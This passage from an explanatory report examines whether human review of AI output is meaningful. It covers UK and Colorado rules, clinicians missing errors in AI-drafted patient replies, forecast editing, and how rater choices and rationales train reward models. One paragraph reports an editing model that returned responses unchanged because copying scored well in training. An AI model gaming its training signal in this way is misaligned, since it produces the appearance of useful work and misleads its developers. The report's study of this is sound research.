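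The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations to specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

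UK law is now less strict about automated decisions. Organisations can make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision that reviewers only rubber-stamp is therefore not necessarily unlawful, but the organisation must provide these safeguards. For IPIC, the test would depend on whether a recommended action affects the migrant significantly enough and whether an official who clicked "accept" was meaningfully involved. If the file gave no reasons for accepting the recommendation, the Home Office would find it hard to show whether the official was.

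### Colorado's presumption that scores influence people

Colorado's law on automated decision-making technology, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides for human review after a decision. According to a May 2026 version of the bill from the Colorado General Assembly, a company that uses the technology in a consequential decision must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days if the outcome is bad for the person. That person can ask to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The state's attorney general enforces the law and treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice.

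After taking informal comments until July 2026, the Colorado Attorney General's Office issued draft regulations in August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft set detailed standards for meaningful human review and for deciding when AI "materially influences" a decision. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the draft specified who is qualified to review a rejected applicant's case and which records employers must keep to prove that the review took place. The draft also invited public comment on which of two tests of influence to use.

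The rules of November 2026 presume that an AI score influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it. Without this presumption, a manager could look at a candidate's low score, reject the candidate and say, perhaps sincerely, that the score played no part, and nobody could prove otherwise.

Research on bail only partly supports the presumption. Recommendations changed many decisions in Kentucky, but the Dane County judge would have decided most cases the same way without a recommendation, so the presumption will often be wrong in individual cases. It still seems a reasonable way to decide who must produce the evidence, because the company controls what its staff see and when they see it, and the rejected applicant knows neither.

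The rule also gives companies a reason to think about the order of their review steps. Records from an answer-first design would show what the manager concluded before seeing the score and whether that conclusion changed afterwards, which is more direct evidence of independent judgement than a signature or a training certificate. Over many cases, they would also show how often managers give up their own view when the score contradicts it. If that happened nearly every time, the company would have trouble calling its review meaningful.

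## Editing AI drafts and forecasts

A company that has to show its reviewers had real influence might point to their edits, since software can record every word they changed. Hospitals have collected many such records. Patients write to their doctors through online portals, and an AI system drafts a reply, which a clinician has to review but does not have to change before sending. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes.

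### Eighteen drafts, four of them dangerous

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. According to Medical Economics, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

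At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four errors.

Some physicians must also have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. At least 13 missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four changed something else. For the ketoacidosis message, which 15 physicians got wrong, the number is at least six.

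Afterwards, 15 of the 20 physicians said the drafts were safe to use, although 19 had just sent at least one reply containing an error. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. Because every physician worked from drafts, the simulation didn't measure how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing their own replies.

Real drafts contain similar problems. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician checked 100 drafts from Stanford's health system and found errors in 57. The error rate across all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers chose many that software had already flagged. Of the 57 faulty drafts, 54 had errors of clinical reasoning, so better wording alone would have fixed few of them. Only 16 had problems with communication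 or readability.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

Clinicians don't use most AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists several live deployments in which clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one, the rate later rose to 36%, but clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

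*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a similar rate of 19.4% among 75 staff at a New York health system. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read for no benefit. Even so, the drafts reduced the time patients waited for a reply by about 7%.

Clinicians at a Dutch teaching hospital were more willing to use AI drafts. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 of them for 16 weeks as they answered 919 messages. The clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time, but more than half of those replies matched less than 10% of the draft's wording. Only about a quarter of all replies started from a draft and kept more than 10% of its wording.

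| Median time | Blank reply | Draft, at least 10% match |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting to reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians who kept some of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading, and the difference in total time was not significant. The hospital had blocked one-click sending as a safety measure, so some of the extra reading time may have been spent on the review it wanted. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, and those messages may have differed from the ones they answered without one.

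The same problem affects newer results. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarises a retrospective study in which clinicians took longer to reply after gaining access to an AI drafting tool, but replied faster when they used it. Their after-hours work did not decrease. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, concludes that drafts can slow communication unless clinicians engage with them. Alternatively, clinicians may use drafts mainly for questions they could have answered quickly anyway.

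*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each to edit, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital could probably save time by giving the software better access to the appointment book, without reducing physicians' attention to medical content.

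### Changing the wording or changing the advice

In this invented example, a patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, writes to ask what to take for a sore knee. Ibuprofen is a poor choice because taking it with apixaban increases the risk of serious bleeding.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| AI draft | Thank you for your message. For your knee pain, you can take ibuprofen with food for up to a week. Please contact us if it does not improve. |
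| Stylistic edit | I'm sorry your knee is hurting! Ibuprofen should help, and it's gentler on the stomach if you have it with a meal. Give it a week, then let me know how you're getting on. |
| Substantive edit | Thank you for your message. For your knee pain, you can take paracetamol, but not ibuprofen, which could cause bleeding with your apixaban. Please contact us if it does not improve. |

The stylistic edit keeps only nine of the draft's 28 words but leaves in all of the bad advice, while the substantive edit keeps 22 words and removes the dangerous advice. A manager who judged the reviews by how much text changed would conclude that the clinician who made the stylistic edit had been more careful.

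Researchers often use measures of this kind. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues calculated how many words the draft and the final reply shared. They also reported a percentage of "words adjusted", which was only the difference in length between the two texts, so a complete rewrite of the same length would have scored zero. These measures can help researchers judge whether clinicians find drafts useful, but not whether anyone checked the facts.

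The Dutch paper also includes a real example of a substantive edit. A patient had asked about sending in a stool sample after a norovirus infection, and the draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician saw that the sample was for a test of gut inflammation, so they changed the advice to four weeks after the virus and added that a high result might call for further tests.

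Clinicians can edit most AI drafts and still miss most errors of a particular kind. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department in which clinicians edited 48 of 58 AI-drafted discharge documents (83%). They removed 18 of 22 statements that the child's records did not support (82%), but corrected only six of 22 abbreviations that the AI had expanded wrongly (27%). Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential, so the missed errors may have done little harm.

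Yesil recommends that hospitals use software to compare the drafts with the final records. This would show which passages nobody changed, but someone would still have to check whether those passages were true.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes that an AI had drafted from recordings of 200 appointments. Clinicians most often changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests or procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). They changed language style much less often (7.2%). In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, however, clinicians talked a good deal about cutting repetition and making the notes sound professional.

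The amount of editing also varies widely among physicians. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left about 15% of the notes untouched. One physician changed 2% of the words on average and another changed 69%. Specialties differed too, but a gap that wide probably reflects personal habit as well as the quality of the drafts. The amount of editing is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the final note is correct.

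### What the draft leaves out

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's judgement to stay close to whatever they saw first. In the invented example, even the clinician who corrected the painkiller answered only the question the draft had answered. A clinician writing without a draft might have asked whether the knee was swollen or whether the patient had fallen, since a blood thinner can cause bleeding into a joint.

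AI drafts seem especially weak at asking such questions. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that paid clinicians had written to 300 real patient messages. It estimated how much text a clinician would have to delete from each draft, and how much they would have to add, to match the clinician-written reply.

Drafts from three models small enough for hospitals to run on their own computers covered, on average, only 26% of what the clinicians had written. Only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, so clinicians would have had to delete the rest. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations raised the matching share to 15% but lowered coverage to 16%. Asking patients for more information was one of the models' main weaknesses. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing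 to Patients* (2026), an account of research from the same group, warns that errors and unnecessary detail can give physicians more editing to do.

A low match does not always mean a bad draft, because two good clinicians may answer the same message differently. The estimate also assumes that clinicians know what reply they want and edit until they have it. A clinician anchored on the draft might never think of the missing question, and so would finish sooner than the estimate predicts and send the patient a worse reply. Short editing times could therefore come from good drafts or from clinicians who accepted the draft's framing of the problem.

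Direct evidence of anchoring in patient messages is limited. Hu and colleagues describe a simulation in which six radiation oncologists answered invented messages with and without AI drafts. The AI's replies contained more education and less direct instruction than the physicians' replies, which became more alike when the physicians used drafts. This could mean that the drafts reminded everyone of the same important points, or that everyone left out the same ones. About 7% of the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

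Anchoring is easier to measure with numbers, because researchers can calculate how far a person's final estimate is from the machine's.

### Forecasts that people could adjust

People often refuse to use a statistical model that forecasts better than they do, especially after seeing it make a mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could change its output.

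In the first study, participants forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 1 to 100. They were given nine facts about each student and earned a bonus for accurate forecasts. They learned that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 points on average. Most of them then had to choose between using the model for all 20 forecasts and making their own without seeing the model's. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

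The second study used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. The third used the maths test again and varied the size of the permitted change.

| Study | Participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maths test | 288 | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 points); 73% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| 2. Airline passengers | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
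| 3. Maths test | 816 | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 points); 71% (5 points); 68% (2 points) |

People found being allowed to change a forecast by two points almost as attractive as being allowed to change it by ten. They also changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to. In the first study, those who could move each forecast by up to ten points moved it by 4.7 on average.

In the first and third studies, the groups that could change the model's forecasts were significantly more accurate than the group that could not. In the second study, people who could adjust each forecast by up to five ranks did only slightly better, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.097). Those who could make unlimited changes to ten forecasts did no better, partly because some of them changed the forecasts a lot.

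Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the gains to more people using the model, and note that participants' adjustments often made its forecasts worse.

The first study also shows strong anchoring. Another group saw all the model's forecasts and could change them freely. Their final answers were 8.2 points from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. Anchoring made people more accurate here because the model was better at the task than they were, but anchoring on a wrong draft would do harm.

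### Acceptance or a feeling of control

In the first round of a fourth study, researchers assigned each of the 818 participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to ten points or change them freely. Participants then learned how well they had done and chose a method for a second round.

People who could change the model's forecasts were more satisfied with their method, but those who could change them freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to use them unchanged. After seeing their results, only the people who had used the model unchanged became less satisfied and less confident. In the second round, 30% of those who had been free to make changes chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been free to make changes.

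These results support the view that editing usefully makes people more willing to rely on a model, since people who felt some control kept using one that outperformed them. They equally support the view that editing gives people a feeling of control without improving their judgement. Which effect matters more depends on whether people can refuse the model and how much their edits worsen its output.

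A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine, using the rates of choosing the model from the third study and the average errors from the second round of the fourth, where people's own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 points. It assumes that as many people would choose the model with unlimited editing as with limited editing, which was roughly true in the fourth study.

| Rule | Share using the model | Average error when they use it | Average error for everyone |
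|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 47% | 18.2 | 21.5 |
| Changes of up to 10 points | 70% | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| Unlimited changes | 70% | 20.3 | 21.5 |
| Everyone must use the model unchanged | 100% | 18.2 | 18.2 |

Limited editing improves the average by 1.6 points, almost entirely because more people use the model. With unlimited editing, the edits do enough damage to cancel that gain. An organisation that could apply the model to every case would do best.

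These figures are only illustrative, because people chose their own methods in the second round and the more careful ones may have chosen the model. People who could edit without limit also did better in the first two studies, where they all had to look at the model's forecasts.

Limiting edits could make forecasts less accurate when people have information that the model lacks. Fildes and colleagues (2009), cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that when experts in supply-chain companies adjusted sales forecasts, large adjustments improved accuracy but small ones did not. A planner who knows that a big customer has just gone bankrupt has good reason to make a large change, and a limit of a few per cent would prevent it.

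Clinicians review AI-drafted patient messages to catch the AI's errors, so greater acceptance of the drafts is not a benefit in itself. Participants in the fourth study became more tolerant of the model's errors when they could edit its forecasts. That tolerance helps when people's own forecasts would be worse, but it is a drawback when they have to notice that a system is failing, as the physicians in the heart-sound study had to. No comparable experiment described here tested whether editing drafts makes clinicians more tolerant of errors, and the forecasting result may not apply to them because a forecast is much simpler than a medical reply.

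### Making people change something

None of the studies described here tested a minimum-edit rule, which would require reviewers to change a certain amount of a draft before sending it. Clinicians could send drafts unchanged after reviewing them, and the forecasters were allowed to make adjustments but did not have to.

A rule requiring edits would have affected the seven to nine physicians who sent each faulty draft unchanged in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. Some might have found the error while looking for something to change. Others would probably have made a trivial edit, such as replacing "Hello" with "Hi". Even among the physicians who chose to edit, at least four left each error in place, and people who edit only because they have to would presumably look less carefully.

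Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and the rule would have required a change to those too. Each unnecessary change takes time and could introduce a mistake. With forecasts, a minimum would force people to make the small adjustments that did not help the supply-chain experts.

The rule would also make the records less informative, because every reply would look reviewed. When editing is optional, an edit at least suggests that someone wanted the text to be different, and an unedited reply gives an auditor a reason to look closer. Under the rule, developers who train models on edits would also collect changes that nobody thought necessary.

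Requiring clinicians to check something specific might be more promising. Before sending advice about a painkiller, for example, they could be required to confirm which of the patient's other drugs they had checked it against. This would direct attention to the apixaban in the invented example, without making clinicians edit drafts that were already correct. They might still come to click through the check out of habit, especially if it appeared for every message.

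Software could flag suspicious drafts so that only those get a second check. Chen and colleagues had an AI system look for errors in drafts by comparing them with clinicians' replies to similar messages. It identified 64% of the broad types of error that a physician had found, and about 60% of the types it reported were correct. That is too unreliable to replace review, but it might be good enough for flagging drafts.

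Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to review drafts as usual, make a minimum edit or carry out a specific check. They could plant errors in a small share of the drafts, as Ghosh and colleagues did with AI plans.

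## Choosing between AI responses and writing why

A clinician who edits a draft sees only one version, and its mistakes aren't marked. Software can instead show several AI answers to the same question and have the person choose one. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the person can see that without knowing the subject.

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 online participants and one question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants first answered the question, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct, or Germany. Participants then answered three questions, including the original one.

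People who read contradictory passages rated the AI's ability lower. They were also more likely to keep their own first answer.

| What the passages said | People whose first answer differed from the AI's | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 38 | 36 (95%) |
| All wrong | 19 | 18 (95%) |
| Two right, one wrong | 38 | 27 (71%) |
| Two wrong, one right | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The first two rows include people who read only one passage. In the last two rows, "the AI's answer" means the majority answer. Contradictions reduced people's willingness to follow the AI by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but this looks more like general wariness than a better ability to tell good answers from bad.

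Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that contradictions improved comprehension. The raw scores were similar, and the gain appears only after statistical adjustment for factors such as the share of passages that were correct. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, they found a gain with two passages. But two passages contradict each other exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so no adjustment can separate the effect of the contradiction from the effect of having seen one right answer. An adjustment can separate these effects with three passages, but the researchers found no significant gain there.

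Participants' comments suggest that some of them read more carefully. One wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider" the information. But another just went with the majority, and felt confident because two of the three passages named Germany.

Newer studies also find that people react to contradictions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and these had arisen by chance, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

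In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models, each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three models than with one, but five brought no further gain. They relied too much on models that largely agreed. One dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams answering questions with two AI systems. Teams did better when the systems agreed, and rejected more good advice when they disagreed. Agreement also made errors worse when both systems were wrong.

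### When the answers share a mistake

Agreement between two AI answers is weaker evidence that they are right if the answers tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose 100 yes-or-no questions each get two AI answers, and each answer is right 80% of the time. In the second column of this invented example, when one answer is wrong, the other is also wrong 75% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
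|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Chance of error when they agree | 6% | 17% |
| Score of someone who always picks the better answer | 96 | 85 |

A single answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. A second answer that agrees cuts this to 6% if the errors are independent, but only to 17% if they mostly overlap. The reader sees two matching answers in both cases.

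A model asked the same question repeatedly is especially likely to repeat its mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which students asked AI models difficult science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Today's best models would probably make far fewer errors on these questions. The more lasting finding is that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than a smaller model but no more accurate. Consistency was still a weak sign that an answer was right for every model in the main study.

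Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that errors are more strongly correlated between more accurate models. On one set of questions, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A person shown all 15 answers would therefore almost always see the right one, but would need some way of recognising it other than picking the most common answer.

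### Choosing between two wrong answers

Suppose someone asks an AI system for the capital of Australia and gets two answers. Answer A is Sydney, "the country's largest city and its main business centre". Answer B is Melbourne, "where parliament first met in 1901". Both descriptions are accurate, but the capital is Canberra.

| | Must choose A or B | Can also choose "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Person who knows it is Canberra | Has to endorse a wrong answer | Rejects both |
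| Person who does not know | Picks whichever sounds better | Probably does the same, unless the contradiction makes them look it up |

Without a "neither" option, the record shows that a person reviewed two answers and preferred Sydney. A manager could easily mistake this for approval, although the person may have known that both were wrong. The option lets people who know the correct answer reject both. It helps people who don't know much less, because two confident answers give them no hint that the correct one may be missing.

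As well as asking people which answer is better, an organisation could ask whether that answer is good enough to use. This second question matters more to someone about to act on the answer, while the first matters more to AI developers, who collect these comparisons in large numbers to train their models.

### How a choice trains a model

Preference data record which of two or more responses a person preferred. Developers usually pay raters to produce them, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting them from ordinary users who compare two answers to their own questions. A chatbot user who picks the better answer may then be reviewing it for their own use while also helping to train the next model.

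Developers often use the choices to train a reward model, which is software that gives each response a score *r*. In the common Bradley-Terry method, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Training adjusts the scores so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

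The formula contains only the difference between the scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 88%, and it is also 88% if they score −7 and −9. A choice between two responses therefore gives the reward model no information about whether either is good. If raters prefer Sydney to Melbourne, training raises the score of Sydney relative to Melbourne without comparing either with Canberra.

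In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the chip company NVIDIA required raters to say which of two responses was better and by how much. The researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences, but raters could choose "Neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

The researchers discarded those votes. In a larger project the next year, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), they removed a pair if even one rater chose "neither". This keeps meaningless rankings out of the training data, but the reward model never learns that both responses were bad. The rule can also remove good pairs. If each of five raters wrongly chose "neither" on 2% of them, nearly 10% would be lost.

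Rating each response separately supplies some of the missing information. The 2024 raters also scored every response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so they could give two bad responses the low scores they deserved. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, a model trained on the helpfulness scores got 93.0% and the best one trained only on choices got 92.7%. A model trained first on the scores and then on the choices got 93.7%, which a further adjustment raised to 94.1%.

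### Pasting a passage to support a rating

Some projects also require raters to give a rationale. The best test of this requirement was done well before chatbots became common. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to judge how relevant 700 web pages were to particular searches. In one version, workers only gave a rating. In the other, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. The researchers compared the ratings with those of trained assessors.

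| | Rating only | Rating and pasted passage |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's accuracy | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers' combined ratings | 86% | 92% |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers got these gains without reading the passages. They suggest that workers do the same mental work in both versions, because they have to read the page to decide, and that the rationale only makes this work explicit. This explanation fits experienced workers best, since new workers took longer to get used to the version with a rationale. Only about 8% of workers completed the 20 tasks that counted as experience, but those workers supplied about half the ratings.

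The requirement may have worked mainly by stopping people from clicking at random. Suppose that a careful worker is right 85% of the time and a random clicker 50% (both figures are invented). Accuracy would then rise from 65% to 80% if the share of random ratings fell from 57% to 14%. Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, so some careless ones may also have avoided the longer version. Either effect is useful to people who buy ratings, but neither would help a doctor or judge who was already paying attention.

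The passages were more useful when the researchers compared them with each other. Accurate workers tended to paste similar text, so leaving out ratings whose passages overlapped little with anyone else's raised the combined accuracy from 92% to 96%. In another version, a second worker saw the first worker's rating and passage and could change the rating. These reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones.

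Software can check that a pasted passage appears on the page, and the worker has to open the page and look for it. Most review software instead asks for reasons, and a worker can write one such as "Benefits outweigh risk" without opening the page, and software can't check it in the same way. McDonnell and colleagues note that in earlier work, requiring open-ended comments had led many workers to submit unhelpful text.

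### Written reasons and edits at NVIDIA

In a 2024 NVIDIA project, raters explained in their own words why they preferred one AI response to another, for about 7,000 pairs of responses. The researchers then tested whether these reasons helped in training. They trained one model to write a comparison of the two responses before naming the better one, as the raters had done, and another to name the better one straight away. The first scored 88.1% on RewardBench and the second 90.0%.

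The researchers suggest that a model may learn less from people's explanations of why one response is better than it can infer on its own. They also caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure. The result concerns what a model learns from the reasons. Writing them could still have made the raters choose more carefully, but every rater had to write one, so there was no comparison group.

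*HelpSteer3-Preference* has the same limitation. More than 6,400 raters compared 40,476 pairs of responses and justified each choice in one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on the choices beat earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two tests. But the project also used specialist raters, stricter recruitment and more varied questions, any of which could explain the gain.

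Both projects filtered the data by the raters' scores, not their written reasons. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings that were closest together and dropped the pair if even those differed too much. In the 2024 data, this and the removal of near-ties raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. That increase is weak evidence of better quality, since removing disagreements always raises agreement. Scores alone don't distinguish a lone rater who spots an error the others missed from a careless one. A written reason could help, but the filtering rule didn't require anyone to read it.

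A sister project, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), made more use of what people wrote. One group of raters wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each AI response. A separate group then edited the response to follow that feedback and summarised their changes. The researchers used the results to train one model to give feedback and another to make edits.

At first, editors often ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed. These edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, whereas edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. The researchers point out that deleting text is easier than writing it. They had some of the bad edits redone and kept the bad versions as examples of what the model should avoid.

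The researchers used an AI model to check each comment against the editor's summary of changes, and removed comments that the summary did not address, since editors had presumably ignored them. This takes little effort, but it relies on what editors said they had changed. A comment about a wrong date would pass if the editor claimed to have corrected the date but hadn't. Comparing the two versions of the text would be a stricter check.

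The trained editing model returned many responses unchanged. The researchers suspect that copying is an easy way to score well in training, because people's edits leave most of the text as it was, so they added unchanged copies to the examples of bad edits. The finished system gives feedback on several drafts and edits them. In March 2025 it scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, slightly above the leading reasoning models of the time. This result shows that edits can be valuable training data when someone has told the editors what to fix, but it doesn't show that editing improved the editors' own judgement.

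None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 described here randomly assigned some preference raters to write a reason and others not to. The closest, *JudgmentBench* (2026), compared choosing the better of two AI outputs with scoring outputs against a rubric, a list of criteria that makes people consider one aspect at a time. Choosing identified the better output more reliably and took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for the rubric. Better outputs in the test were usually longer, and people tend to prefer longer text, which may explain part of the advantage. Still, the result suggests that a more laborious judgement is not necessarily a better one.

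### Defending a choice one did not make

Many clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts were too short to explain anything. Psychologists have shown that people can write a long, specific reason for a choice they never made, so a detailed reason may be less trustworthy than it looks.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They then used sleight of hand to give some people the photo they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and that when they didn't notice, they gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. In later experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, but some still defended the opposite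 of the view they had just expressed.

Wu repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty online raters each compared pairs of responses, chose the better one and explained why on the next page. Four times per rater, that page showed the rejected response under a heading that presented it as their choice. Raters did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

One rater, given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose the one about the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other explanation, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the rater praised it for its "specific and accurate information". Reasons written after an unnoticed swap were as long as genuine ones and took as much time to write, so a manager could not have used length or writing time to tell them apart.

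The experiment shows that a fluent, relevant reason is weak evidence of how someone decided, but it does not show that raters usually invent their reasons. The page with the text box did not show both responses together, so raters had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing, perhaps because they took it for a software fault. Nine people reported no swaps during the task but described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the reasons also matched the response the rater had originally chosen, so raters did sometimes give their real reason.

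This may be partly because many raters had no firm preference to begin with. Raters in Wu's study agreed with the original dataset's labels only 56% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten raters repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 59% if they had called it slightly better. People asked to justify a slight preference may therefore give a confident explanation for a choice that was close to a guess.

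Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether raters have real preferences before combining their answers. When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts can depend on raters who may not have had a settled view, though it does not prove that the remaining raters were right.

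Unreliable choices on close cases are also particularly damaging in training. Wu trained reward models on data with some choices reversed. Reversing the clearest 30% of cases did little harm, but reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed the useful signal. When 10% were reversed at random, accuracy on the usual test fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer would probably not notice.

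Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose. A rater who has written "the dates must be right" can then check the dates in both responses, and an auditor can see whether the choice fits that criterion. Raters then use the rationale to make the decision rather than to defend it afterwards, which is consistent with Lerner and Tetlock's findings on when accountability helps. Wu did not test the idea, and raters could learn to write the same criteria every time.

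### Reasons that an AI wrote

In 2016, McDonnell and colleagues reasonably expected rationales to discourage cheating, because inventing a plausible one would take at least as much effort as doing the task honestly. A rater can now paste both responses into a chatbot, ask why the first is better and get two good sentences in a few seconds.

Crowd workers started using AI for writing tasks soon after ChatGPT appeared. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated, partly from their keystrokes, that 33% to 46% had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use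 by about half.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The true share may be higher, because more experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed them. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

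These figures come from writing tasks in general, not from rationales for preference data. NVIDIA prohibited its raters from using AI and recruited them more selectively, so fewer of them may have used it. But a rationale is short and tedious to write, and it comes after the decision, so it is an obvious task to give to a chatbot.

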